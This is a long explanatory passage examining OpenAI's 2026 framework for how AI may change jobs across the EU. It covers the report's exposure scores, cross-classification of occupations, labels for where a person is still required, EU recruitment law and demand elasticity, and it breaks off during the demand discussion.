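# OpenAI's 2026 report on how AI may change jobs across the European Union

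## What the report is and what it says

*The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* is a 17-page report on how artificial intelligence may change jobs in the 27 member states of the European Union. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published it on 29 June 2026. Its author, Alex Martin Richmond, is an economist at the company. She sorts about 2,600 occupations into four groups by how AI may affect them in the near term. Some may gain workers as AI makes their services cheaper, some are candidates for automation, some will mostly keep their workers but change the work they do, and the rest face less immediate change. She then estimates the share of European workers in each group.

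The European report adapts a method that OpenAI first applied to the United States. The American report, which OpenAI summarized in *Modeling an AI jobs transition* on 25 April 2026, covered 921 occupations and 148 million jobs. European occupations, licensing rules and employment statistics differ from American ones, so Richmond could not apply the American results directly. She kept the American scores for what AI can do and made new estimates for nearly everything else.

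Richmond is a member of OpenAI Economic Research, the company's team of economists. She studies AI's impact on workers and the labour market, according to the World Bank (2026), which featured her as the speaker at a November talk on the framework. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist and a professor at Duke University, wrote the foreword. OpenAI (2024) announced him as its first chief economist. The company sells the technology whose effects Richmond estimates, and it gains when Europeans adopt AI. This is a good reason to check how she reached each estimate, though it does not make the estimates wrong.

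### The launch in Brussels and Sintra

In the foreword, Chatterji ties the publication to his visit to Brussels and to a meeting of the European Central Bank. On the day of release, he spoke in Brussels at an event on AI and the future of work hosted by the news outlet Politico. According to 观察者网's *OpenAI首席经济学家：欧洲就业问题没有“一刀切”答案* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Politico's reporting, he argued that each member state needs its own plan, since AI will affect a country that relies on services differently from one that relies on manufacturing. He also argued that national plans should complement EU action, and that finding out which measures work takes a budget and experiments. Schaefer (2026), in *Can Europe's social model survive AI?*, also reports his argument that no single approach will suit the whole European workforce. Richmond's country figures only partly support this argument,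 because they reflect each country's mix of occupations but leave out differences in national institutions.

The following day Chatterji was in Sintra, Portugal, for the ECB's annual forum. The ECB's programme (2026) lists a 45-minute conversation about AI between him and Philip Lane, the bank's chief economist. AI came up in nearly every discussion at the forum, according to Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026). This matters to central bankers because widespread job losses could change both growth and inflation.

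Chatterji said that AI's ability to do a task does not mean it will replace the person who does it, Bloomberg reported in *AI won't be substitute for human workers, OpenAI economist says*. He gave the example of his father, an economist who ran regressions, a standard statistical technique, with punch cards on a mainframe until he put a personal computer in his office in 1985. The computer made that part of his job far easier and, over time, made him more productive. Chatterji also pointed to software development, where jobs had not shrunk as much as people had predicted.

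Both examples show that a job can be highly open to automation and survive, but not how often that happens. Bloomberg's headline is much more reassuring than the document OpenAI had published the day before, in which Richmond places one in seven European workers in occupations with higher automation potential.

### From exposure to jobs

Economists who study AI and work usually begin with exposure, the extent to which AI could do a job's tasks. Richmond asks how that capability changes the labour market, which cannot be determined from exposure alone. If AI can do most of an occupation's tasks, employers might automate the job, reorganize it around the duties that still need a person, or hire more people because lower costs bring in new customers.

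Two of Richmond's examples are employment agents, who match people with jobs, and travel agents, who plan trips. She finds no physical, legal or relational reason why a person must do either kind of work. Yet she expects automation pressure on employment agents and growth for travel agents, because she estimates that lower prices would lead to many more purchases of travel planning but relatively few more of employment agents' services.

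She therefore combines three measures:

- Technical exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them.
- Human necessity is a physical, legal or relational reason why a person must still deliver the work, such as a nurse's bedside care or a legal guardian's formal responsibility for someone else's welfare.
- Demand elasticity is the percentage by which purchases of an occupation's output rise when its price falls by one percent.

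In the foreword, Chatterji also includes the usage patterns OpenAI observes on ChatGPT as part of the analysis, but the rule that sorts European occupations does not use them. Richmond acknowledges in an appendix that the European analysis, unlike the American one, does not check its classifications against data on how Europeans use AI.

### The four groups

Richmond expects the least near-term change for the largest group. The worker numbers in this table are her percentages applied to a total of 208.4 million employed people.

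| Group | What puts an occupation there | Share of EU employment | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less immediate change | Technical exposure below 50% | 47% | about 98 million |
| Likely to reorganize | High exposure and no expected gain in employment, but people mostly remain necessary | 27% | about 56 million |
| Higher automation potential | High exposure, no clear human necessity, and too little new demand to offset the labour saved | 14% | about 29 million |
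| May grow with AI | High exposure, and new demand that outweighs the labour saved | 12% | about 25 million |

Richmond cites travel agents and renewable energy consultants as examples of work that may grow. For consultants, the reasoning is that lower prices make more energy projects viable. She cites employment agents and customer service representatives as examples of work with higher automation potential.

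She names no example for the other two groups in her table of selected occupations. The table does include secondary-school literature teachers and general-care nurses, with the comment that human delivery remains central, which fits either group. If AI could do or speed up at least half of a teacher's tasks, and employment was not expected to grow as a result, teaching would count as likely to reorganize. With lower exposure, it would fall in the group facing less immediate change. The table has no column for exposure, so it doesn't show which group teaching belongs to.

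Richmond's percentages refer to people aged 15 to 74 who were in work in 2025, so converting them to numbers of people requires a total for roughly the same group. Trading Economics' *European Union Employed Persons*, which republishes figures from the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, gives 208.4 million for the last quarter of that year but doesn't specify an age range. The Brussels Times' *EU labour market shifts as millions find work, but instability persists* uses Eurostat data for ages 15 to 74. It reports that the 4.4 million people who left the labour force after that quarter were 2.1% of those who had been employed, which implies a total of about 210 million. The Brussels Times' *EU employment hits record high, but gender gaps persist across nations* gives a smaller total, 197.7 million, because it covers only ages 20 to 64. Using it would make every number in the table about 5%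 lower.

These are counts of people, not full-time jobs. Eurostat's *Employment* (2025) defines employed people as those who worked at least an hour in the survey week for pay, profit or family gain, or who were temporarily away from a job, so a student with one weekly shift counts as much as a full-time accountant. Richmond rounds her EU shares to whole percentages, so each worker number could be off by about a million from rounding alone.

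### The classifications behind the numbers

No single source has all the information Richmond needs. The exposure scores describe American occupations, the job descriptions are European, and the head counts exist only for broad international groups. Much of her method therefore consists of matching these sources to each other.

ESCO, short for European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations, is the EU's official classification of skills and occupations. It divides work finely, with separate entries for "crisis situation social worker" and "literature teacher at secondary school". Richmond uses 2,609 of its occupations. The exposure scores come from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks people do in them.

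Richmond gives European occupations the scores of their American counterparts, using the official crosswalk, a table that links occupations in ESCO to those in O*NET. The matches are often inexact. Most ESCO occupations have one or a few counterparts, but some have as many as 20, in which case the score is a weighted average.

Employment figures use another system, the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO). Each added digit in an ISCO code narrows the group, so code 2 covers professionals and code 23 covers teaching professionals. Richmond uses European employment data at the two-digit level. *Employed persons by detailed occupation (ISCO-08 two digit level)*, which the European Institute for Gender Equality republishes from Eurostat, lists 43 groups, three of them military. The 2,609 ESCO occupations average about 60 per group. The table gives the number of teaching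 professionals in a country but not how many teach literature in secondary schools, so Richmond has to estimate how the workers in each group divide among its occupations.

### A map and not a forecast

Richmond describes her results as a map for preparation, not a forecast, and OpenAI's *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity* (2026), the summary on the company's website, uses the phrase "planning map". To forecast employment, she would need to know how fast firms will adopt AI and how much of the savings they will pass on to customers, and she has no data on either. Instead, she asks whether each occupation would need more or fewer workers if the productivity of the tasks that AI can affect rose by 10%.

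The 14% figure is the share of people who work in occupations with higher automation potential, not the share who will lose their jobs. Everyone in such an occupation counts towards the 14%, even if AI were to shrink it by only 2%. The label also describes only the main pressure on an occupation, so individual workers, employers and regions may fare quite differently. Occupations labelled "less immediate change" are not necessarily safe, because Richmond looks only at the near term, and Chatterji warns in the foreword that gradual effects now could give way to substantial ones later.

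The figures for human necessity, demand and employment effects also warrant caution because they were not measured in European workplaces. They are estimates from a model that works from job descriptions and structured assumptions. Richmond lists the exact prompts and the model snapshot among the things needed to reproduce the estimates, which suggests that a language model produced them.

Richmond does not predict how many jobs will disappear, but she does recommend the framework as an early-warning tool. It is useful for that purpose only if the occupations it singles out later come under more pressure than others, so the groups can still be tested despite the disclaimer.

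### The method in order

The calculation runs from single occupations to whole countries:

1. Richmond starts with the 2,609 ESCO occupations and uses the crosswalk to give them technical exposure scores. For 136 of them no score exists, and she leaves those without a group. That leaves 2,473.
2. She gives each occupation one human-necessity category: physical, regulatory or accountability-based, relational, or a residual category where none of these applies.
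3. She estimates demand elasticity from the question of how much more customers would buy over the next two to three years if the price fell by 10%.
4. She estimates what a 10% rise in the productivity of AI-exposed tasks would do to employment. The direct effect is the labour saved at fixed output, the scale effect is the labour added because output grows, and the net employment effect is the sum of the two.
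5. She sorts the occupations. Those with exposure below 50% go to less immediate change. Among the others, a positive net employment effect leads to the group that may grow with AI. The remainder are likely to reorganize if human necessity is high or if the expected decline is no more than half a percent, and otherwise they have higher automation potential.
6. She estimates how the workers in each ISCO two-digit group divide among the four transition groups, and multiplies those shares by Eurostat's employment figures for 2025.
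7. She adds up the results for each member state and for the EU.

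## Measuring which European jobs AI could do

The exposure scores in the European report are based on judgments made in 2023 about American tasks. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much work in the United States could be done faster with large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind ChatGPT. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. Richmond converted the paper's task ratings into scores for American occupations, then used the crosswalk to apply those scores to European occupations.

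### What counted as exposed

O*NET lists 19,265 tasks, from setting up mechanical ventilators to emailing customers a confirmation of their purchase. Eloundou and colleagues wanted to know whether access to an LLM would cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half, at equal quality. Quality was equal if the recipient of the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. Each task went into one of three classes:

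- No exposure: an LLM would not halve the time, or would make the result worse.
- Direct exposure: an LLM could halve the time on its own, through a product such as ChatGPT.
- Exposure with added software: an LLM could not do so on its own, but software that developers could build on top of it would.

Eloundou and colleagues collected one set of ratings from people and another from an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The people were Eloundou and colleagues themselves and contractors who had reviewed the output of earlier models for OpenAI. People and GPT-4 agreed on 82% of ratings if both kinds of exposure count in full. The contractors knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, which Eloundou and colleagues concede may have biased their judgment of unfamiliar work. The contractors usually could not see which occupation an activity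 belonged to.

The ratings count a task as exposed if AI would let a person finish it in half the time, whether or not AI could finish it alone, so they do not separate help from replacement. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) report in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* that participants at a Brussels workshop in June complained that people often mistake a job's exposure for its risk of displacement. Richmond tries to avoid this confusion in later steps.

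### Credit for software that did not yet exist

To score each occupation, Eloundou and colleagues averaged the ratings of its tasks, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. They calculated scores with no credit, half credit and full credit for tasks that depend on added software, and preferred half credit.

This rule strongly affects the results. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) applied each version of the rule to GPT-4's ratings and counted the Americans working in occupations that score above 50%. The table's last column gives their counts, and the other figures come from Eloundou and colleagues.

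| Credit for tasks that need added software | Average occupation score, human raters | Average occupation score, GPT-4 | American workers in occupations above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 14% | 5.5 million |
| Half | 30% | 34% | 36.2 million |
| Full | 46% | 55% | 74.1 million |

The same ratings can put either 5.5 million or 74.1 million people above the exposure threshold, depending on the rule. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle which rule is right, because the choice depends on how much unrealized potential one wants to count as exposure today.

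In *The AI jobs transition framework*, the full American report, Richmond (2026) gives full credit to any task an LLM could affect, either directly or with additional tools. An occupation's score is the share of its task time spent on these tasks. Her American results fit this reading. The average scores she gives for the four groups imply an overall average of about 54%, which is close to the full-credit figure from GPT-4 and far above the half-credit one.

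Full credit is easier to defend in 2026 than it was in 2023, because developers have since built some of the software that the raters had to imagine. But it gives the highest exposure scores of the three measures, which helps explain why 53% of European workers are in the three high-exposure groups.

AI may also save less than half of the working time in a job that scores 50%. If someone spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on exposed tasks and AI halves the time each task takes, it saves ten hours and leaves 30 hours of work. Eloundou and colleagues guessed that real savings would be smaller than their ratings implied.

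### The crosswalk from American to European occupations

The ESCO team built its crosswalk in 2021 and 2022. A language model compared job titles and descriptions and suggested ten European occupations for each American one. Members of the team then decided how the occupations in each pair were related. A second person checked each decision, and a third stepped in if the first two disagreed. The US Department of Labor reviewed the results.

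Exact matches pair occupations of the same scope, narrow and broad matches pair occupations of different scope, and close matches pair occupations that are similar but not identical. Richmond uses 4,210 links between 940 American and 2,609 European occupations, and gives the looser matches less weight.

| Type of match | Links | Share of links | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 498 | 12% | 1.00 |
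| Narrow | 227 | 5% | 0.90 |
| Close | 1,432 | 34% | 0.80 |
| Broad | 2,053 | 49% | 0.70 |

With only 498 exact links to go round, at least four in five European occupations have no exact American counterpart.

Suppose that a European occupation has three American counterparts: an exact match with an exposure score of 63%, a close match with 45% and a broad match with 30%. Richmond does not print her formula, but the usual weighted average would be:

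(1.00 × 63 + 0.80 × 45 + 0.70 × 30) ÷ (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.70) = 120 ÷ 2.50 = 48%

The weights make little difference here, since a simple average would give 46%. Excluding the broad match would matter more, because it would raise the score to 55% and move the occupation to the other side of the cutoff.

The weights don't affect the scores of many occupations, because the median European occupation has only one American counterpart and a weighted average of one score is that score. An occupation whose only match is a broad one therefore gets the American score unchanged, even though its low weight indicates a poor match.

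About 5% of the European occupation titles, 136 in all, have no score because none of their American counterparts has one. Their workers still count in the totals, because Richmond divides the workers in each broad employment group among the occupations that do have scores. In effect, she assumes that the unscored occupations resemble the scored ones in the same group.

### Why the cutoff is 50%

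Richmond chose 50% as the cutoff because it best preserves the American division between lower and higher exposure after scores pass through the crosswalk. She did not reuse the American reference line of 15 hours a week, partly because many Europeans work shorter weeks.

So the cutoff is calibrated to an earlier result. Richmond offers no evidence that jobs begin to change once half their task time is exposed, and such a point would be surprising. The cutoff is also unrelated to the method's other 50% threshold, under which Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed only if AI could halve the time it takes. They called that threshold somewhat arbitrary and chose it because raters could easily interpret it.

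The cutoff also discards information, because this step treats an occupation at 51% the same as one at 95% but differently from one at 49%. Richmond doesn't report how many workers are in occupations near the cutoff, or how the four groups would change if it were 45% or 55%, so readers can't tell how much of the 47% in the "less immediate change" group depends on the choice of 50%.

### American task lists and European jobs

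Richmond considers technical exposure the part of her framework that transfers most easily from America to Europe. This is plausible for the ratings themselves. If an LLM can halve the time it takes to draft a contract in Ohio, it can probably do much the same in Austria. However, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that models perform unevenly across languages and that O*NET describes its tasks in English. A score also depends on which tasks fill the working day, and these can differ between countries for the same job title.

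The most direct evidence comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Jimenez Martinez, Villani and colleagues (2026) used a 2022 survey in which workers in 22 European countries described their tasks. Occupation accounted for more of the structured variation in tasks than any other factor they examined, so a score based on occupation is a sensible starting point. Country came second, ahead of industry, workplace and the worker's own characteristics. The researchers conclude that the usual assumption that tasks are identical across countries deserves to be challenged.

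Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, found a much bigger role for tasks. They linked surveys of what workers do to an older index of AI exposure and estimated scores for 108 countries. Differences in tasks explained about 78% of the variation in exposure between countries, and differences in the mix of occupations explained 22%. These figures cover poor countries as well as rich ones, so the split within the EU could be quite different, but the pattern is still relevant. Exposure within the same occupation rises with a country's level of development, largely because workers use computers more, and the gaps are especially wide among managers, professionals and technicians. For example, a bookkeeper who handles paper invoices has less work that an LLM can speed up than one who does everything in a spreadsheet.

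*Explaining Differences in Routine and Nonroutine Work* (2019), an earlier survey-based study, supports this. Across 47 countries, high-skill jobs involved less routine work in richer countries, but middle- and low-skill jobs did not show this trend. American task lists are therefore likely to fit worst in the professional and office occupations where AI exposure is highest. If the same pattern holds within the EU, Richmond's scores are too high for the poorer member states relative to the richer ones. Her country figures don't reflect this difference because she gives an accountant in Romania the same score as one in Sweden.

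Data on the tasks European workers do also exist. De Arcangelis and Mariani (2019), in *Multi-Country Tasks Measures*, compared O*NET with the OECD's survey of adult skills, which covers the United States and much of Europe. For American workers, task measures from the two sources rarely had a correlation below 0.7 (1 would be perfect agreement), and they recommend the survey for research on Europe. The *European database of tasks indices*, from the EU's vocational training agency, Cedefop, combines that survey with two others, one of them an Italian version of O*NET. But it covers only the 14 western member states that joined the EU before 2004, and some of its data date from 2012.

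*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) combines AI ratings of tasks with British workers' own reports of how important each task was in their jobs, so two people with the same job title can have different scores. The sources Richmond cites for the EU include no comparable index, and building one would require a survey with far more detail on tasks than the broad European surveys contain.

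Humlum and Vestergaard handled the mismatch in their study of AI chatbots in Denmark by keeping only the occupations with a clean link between the American and international classifications, according to Lund and colleagues. Richmond wanted shares for the whole workforce, so she could not leave occupations out and accepted many broad matches instead.

### How far exposure indices agree

Researchers have produced many exposure indices since the 2010s. Lund and colleagues cite work by Frank and colleagues, who compared a decade of scores and found that they correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with one another, and that no single score predicted unemployment risk well.

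The scores disagree partly because they describe different technologies. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) explains that older indices of computerization singled out lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs, whereas recent ones give high scores to analytical, administrative and managerial work. Indices built for recent AI can rank occupations very similarly. Lewandowski and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues and another prominent AI index across the broad ISCO groups in the United States.

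The estimated level of exposure depends on which model does the rating. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer models rate the same tasks using the 2023 rubric. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement on ratings fell as low as 57%. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, which describes the same project and includes GPT-4 in the comparison, reports that between 14% and 51% of occupations had high direct exposure, depending on the model.

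Richmond's full-credit measure may be steadier than that. If one model rates a task as directly exposed and another rates it as needing added software, the task still gets the same credit in her scores. But her 50% cutoff makes the level of the scores important. Two raters could put all 2,473 occupations in the same order and still disagree about whether a quarter or three quarters of them clear it. Lund and colleagues note that the models in Yin's study differed most on supervisory jobs and on jobs that mix thinking with physical work. The ratings were stable for jobs that are plainly physical or plainly about language.

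### Ratings from 2023 and AI in 2026

When the human raters judged direct exposure, ChatGPT ran on models from the GPT-3.5 family. Lund and colleagues calculate that the leading models have since gained about 26% on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. The index has no natural unit, so this doesn't mean that AI can do 26% more work. AI has also moved from chatbots that answered questions in 2023 to agents that work through tasks of many steps with a browser and office software. Twelve updates to the O*NET lists since 2023 have added, dropped and re-rated tasks. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that exposure scores quickly become less valid and that researchers should keep revalidating them.

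Richmond gives full credit to tasks that needed added software in 2023, which protects her scores from some of this ageing. If an agent can now do such a task unaided, her score stays the same. It can rise only if AI becomes able to do tasks that raters considered unexposed. Many of those are physical. Others involve meetings, negotiations or counselling. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating these, because AI could help in theory but habits or rules stood in the way.

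Tests on real work give some idea of how far AI agents have progressed, but the results go out of date quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, consists of remote-work projects from real professional settings. Lund and colleagues report that the best agents at the time completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. The test is demanding, because an agent that cannot complete a whole project can still save a worker hours. The result is also weak evidence about agents released a year later.

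Mouchel and colleagues tried to update the ratings themselves. They had seven AI models rerate every O*NET task for a 2026 agent that can browse the web and use standard office programs. With half credit for added software, the new ratings put 69.0 million American workers in occupations above 50%, compared with 36.2 million under the 2023 ratings. The count dropped to 39.0 million when they gave the models more information, including news and research passages and facts about working conditions, and told them to break each task into steps and find the one that takes the most time.

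With full credit, the rule Richmond uses, this more careful version gives 48.7 million, well below the 74.1 million from the old ratings. The new raters classed more work as directly exposed than GPT-4 had, but much less of the rest as work that future software would speed up. The lower total doesn't show that AI is less useful at work than people thought in 2023, because the seven models are small enough to run on a single chip and their answers changed a lot with the instructions. Still, new ratings might not raise exposure for every European occupation.

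Some scores would go up and others down. Mouchel and colleagues also produced a version adjusted to match how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. With half credit, market research analysts rise from 50% to 89% in this version and paralegals from 53% to 86%, while court reporters fall from 96% to 21%. If European jobs follow the same pattern, Richmond's old scores are too low for some analytical work and too high for jobs that depend on physical presence or live interaction.

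Near the cutoff, small revisions are enough to move a job. The European occupation in the worked example scored 48%, so it belongs to the group facing less immediate change. Now suppose that agents learn to speed up one more task in its exact American counterpart, a task that takes two hours of a 40-hour week. The counterpart's score rises from 63% to 68%, and the European score becomes:

(1.00 × 68 + 0.80 × 45 + 0.70 × 30) ÷ 2.50 = 125 ÷ 2.50 = 50%

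The occupation is no longer below the cutoff, and everyone who works in it moves to one of the three high-exposure groups.

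## Deciding where a person is still required

An employer may still need a worker whose job has high technical exposure. For her second measure, human necessity, Richmond places each of the 2,609 occupations in one of three categories or a residual one. The definitions in this table follow the American report, where she explains them more fully, and the shares are European.

| Category | When it applies | Share of occupation titles | Number of titles |
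|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The job takes physical action in the real world, such as in-person care or field inspection | 49% | about 1,280 |
| Regulatory or accountability-based | A licensed person must approve or decide, or a person has to take responsibility for the result | 28% | about 730 |
| Relational | The value of the service depends on trust, care, persuasion, teaching or human connection | 9% | about 235 |
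| None found | None of the above | 14% | about 365 |

When a job needs a person for several reasons, the report classifies it under only one. Physical reasons take priority, followed by regulatory or accountability-based reasons, then relational ones. The 9% classified as relational therefore understates how many jobs depend on relationships. Midwives, for example, need their patients' trust, but the report puts their job in the physical category. A customer's preference for dealing with a human does not count as a reason on its own.

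These shares count titles, not workers, so an occupation with a few hundred workers across Europe counts as much as one with a million. The 14% of titles in the residual category is also different from the 14% of employment with higher automation potential. Richmond weights by employment in a separate chart, and on that basis the residual category should exceed 14%, because her sorting rule appears to draw the whole automation group from it and it also contains occupations that may grow, such as travel agents.

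### Where the labels come from

For the American report, Richmond asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, to categorize each occupation. In an appendix, she describes this step as applying structured rules to job titles and descriptions, so the model presumably followed written rules.

The EU report discloses less about its human-necessity labels, which it calls model-based estimates tailored to European institutions without naming the model. It gives version names for the procedures that estimated demand and productivity effects, but not for the one that estimated human necessity. GPT-5.4 or a close relative is a reasonable guess for the model used.

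Richmond does not compare the labels in either report with the judgment of people who do or regulate these jobs. She also does not show how often a label changes when the same model runs again or when another model assigns the labels. Yin, Vu and Persico found that exposure ratings vary widely between models, and Richmond offers no evidence that necessity labels vary less.

The wording of the job descriptions probably affects the labels too. Richmond notes that the European description of a literature teacher shows live teaching and supervision more clearly than a task list about producing content would. A description without those duties might lead to a different label.

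### The rule applied to Richmond's examples

Richmond discusses enough occupations to test the order of priority. The last column lists other reasons she mentions for keeping a person. These come from the European report, except those for customer service representatives, which come from the American one.

| Occupation | Category | Other grounds she mentions |
|---|---|---|
| General-care nurse | Physical | Licence, responsibility for patient safety |
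| Midwife | Physical | Professional accountability, relationships |
| Legal guardian | Regulatory | Sustained judgment on behalf of a vulnerable person |
| Customs officer | Regulatory | None |
| Secondary-school teacher | Relational | Supervision, safeguarding, responsibility for assessment |
| Crisis social worker | Relational | Professional accountability |
| Employment agent | None found | Compliance advice, negotiation, decisions that affect pay and rights |
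| Customer service representative | None found | Customers' preference for a human, which does not count |

Nurses, midwives and legal guardians fit the rule. A nurse needs a licence and has to be at the bedside, and the physical requirement takes precedence over the regulatory one. A person has to be accountable for a guardian's decisions even if AI keeps the records.

Three other labels are harder to reconcile with it. Richmond labels crisis social workers relational, although their professional accountability should outrank their relationships with clients. She also labels teachers relational, although they are responsible for assessment and safeguarding, and she stresses in the American report that they have to be physically in the classroom. Customs officers search luggage and freight, which resembles the field inspection in her definition of physical work, but she labels them regulatory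 because someone accountable must exercise public authority at the border.

Richmond may be using two rules. She writes that physical reasons take priority when several reasons apply, but also that the category identifies the dominant reason. All three labels make sense if the model picks the dominant reason first and uses the order of priority only when no reason clearly dominates. The American report is similarly inconsistent about nurses. They are an example of relational necessity in the description of a chart, but the main text emphasizes physical care and accountability.

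Such differences change the 49%, 28% and 9% shares but probably not the four transition groups, because the final sorting depends on the strength of human necessity, not its type. Whether an occupation has any reason to require a person matters much more, so customer service representatives and employment agents are the important cases.

### Customers who would rather talk to a person

Richmond thinks AI may already be able to do almost everything a virtual customer service representative does. She acknowledges in the American report that many people still prefer to speak to a human, and that her strict measure doesn't fully capture this preference, while a broader one would count it. OpenAI's web summary is looser and includes customers' wish for human interaction among the reasons people may remain essential.

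The strict rule keeps a habit from being counted as a necessity. But the line is hard to draw, since Richmond also says that relational necessity depends largely on what people prefer today. The difference seems to be whether the relationship is part of the service. A student's trust in a teacher helps the student learn, whereas a refund is worth the same whoever issues it. Some customer service falls in between, such as a call from someone who has just lost their savings to fraud.

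Leaving out customer preferences probably overstates the automation potential of some service jobs. If enough customers would pay more or switch suppliers to reach a person, companies would have a commercial reason to keep human representatives, even though nothing requires them to.

### Employment agents and EU recruitment law

Richmond finds no strict requirement for a human employment agent, but in the same paragraph she describes work that includes compliance advice, negotiation and decisions that can affect pay, job classification and workplace rights. Someone would normally have to be accountable for such decisions.

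The job description may explain the label. ESCO's short description, republished on the website World Of Taxonomy, mentions only matching job seekers with vacancies and advising them on their search. World Of Taxonomy's copy of the international classification describes the wider group that includes employment agents, whose tasks include checking that contracts meet legal requirements and signing them. That group also includes labour contractors, so not every agent signs contracts. Still, a model that relied mainly on the ESCO description would have found little sign of legal responsibility.

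The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on how to apply the high-risk category. They are not strictly binding but will influence regulators, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026).

One of the European Commission's examples is a system that agencies use to rank candidates for vacancies or suggest vacancies to job seekers. This closely matches an employment agent's core task. The Commission considers the system high-risk and allows no exception, because its recommendations directly affect which candidates an agency refers to employers.

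Companies that provide or use high-risk systems have to make human oversight possible. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that human involvement is a condition of complying with the rules and doesn't affect a system's classification, so an agency can't escape the high-risk category by having a caseworker approve each match. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, separately restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* names recruitment among the main examples.

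These rules require human involvement in recruitment, but they don't necessarily protect employment agents' jobs. An agency needs someone to oversee its system, and that person might handle many more candidates than an agent does now. The Commission also exempts some routine tools, such as those that only schedule interviews, and places job seekers' use of their own AI to rank vacancies outside the high-risk recruitment category. The law therefore limits automation inside agencies more than it limits software that lets people bypass them.

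Richmond's label is defensible if human necessity means that a particular kind of worker must deliver the service. But her American definition is wider and includes jobs in which a person still has to take responsibility for the result. By that standard, there is a good case for putting employment agents in the regulatory category. This would probably move them from "higher automation potential" to "likely to reorganize", even though neither AI's capabilities nor demand for their services would have changed.

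### One label for 27 countries

Richmond's sources include Directive 2005/36/EC on the recognition of professional qualifications, which helps people who qualified in one EU member state to practise in another. For general-care nurses and midwives, the directive sets common minimum training requirements, and member states recognize each other's qualifications automatically. A single European label suits these occupations fairly well. For many other professions, each country decides whether to require a licence and which tasks to reserve for licence holders.

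Richmond puts lawyers in the regulatory category across the EU, but the rules on legal advice differ between countries. Germany generally reserves advice on individual legal cases for lawyers and other authorized providers. In Sweden anyone may give legal advice, but only bar association members may use the title *advokat*. A Swedish company could therefore offer legal advice from an AI system without a lawyer's approval, while a German competitor would first have to check whether its service needed authorization.

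Swedish clients may still want a lawyer who is accountable for mistakes, and courts and complex negotiations still need experienced people. But the licence protects less of a lawyer's work in Sweden than in Germany, and using the same label for both countries hides this difference. One of Richmond's questions for future research is how national regulation affects AI adoption within the same occupation.

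### How long the requirements might last

Legal requirements can change quickly. The AI Act's high-risk rules for recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). ActuIA reports that only eight of the 27 member states had named their competent authority by March 2026.

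The EU postponed the oversight duty by 16 months without deciding that people matter less in recruitment. If the new date holds, the legal case for human involvement will be stronger at the end of 2027 than it was when Richmond published her results. The legal need for a person can therefore grow as well as shrink within the two to three years her demand estimates cover.

Physical requirements depend on robotics, and relational ones depend on society's preferences. In the American report, Richmond notes that both may change. Advances in robotics could affect the most occupations, since about half the European titles are physical. They would also make her exposure scores out of date, because the scores don't cover machines that can lift a patient or repair a pipe.

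An occupation that needs a person for several independent reasons should be more secure than one that needs a person for only one. If robots became able to do a midwife's physical tasks, a person would still be needed for professional accountability and the patient's trust. For a warehouse worker who only moves boxes, there might be no other reason to need a person. Both occupations would count as physical today, because Richmond records only one reason for each.

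Even if a job always requires a person, the number of people it requires can change. American court reporters are among the workers most exposed to AI on some measures, but in most jurisdictions a human must certify each transcript. If AI produced the transcripts, one reporter could certify many more of them. Richmond applies the same reasoning to lawyers, who may still be needed but lose jobs if each can handle much more work and lower prices attract few new clients.

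## Estimating demand and sorting jobs into four groups

If legal advice gets cheaper, Europe could end up with fewer lawyers or more, depending on how strongly customers respond to price. This response, called demand elasticity, is the last of Richmond's three measures. In the American report, she calls it the least directly observed part of her framework.

### When cheaper work creates jobs

A productivity gain can have two opposing effects on employment. Each unit of output takes less labour, so an employer who sells the same amount needs fewer people. But if the price also falls, customers may buy more, and producing the extra output takes more labour.

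In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because steam power would become cheap enough for many new purposes. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Richmond applies the idea to labour, where extra demand may offset some or, in the strongest case, all of the labour saved.

Suppose a service costs €10 and customers buy 100 units, spending €1,000. The price then falls to €9. If they now buy 107 units, they spend €963. If they buy 113, they spend €1,017. When wages are the only cost and pay per worker doesn't change, total spending determines how many people the work can support, so employment falls in the first case and rises in the second.

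These two responses correspond to elasticities of 0.7 and 1.3. Economists call demand inelastic below 1, unit elastic at 1, and elastic above 1.

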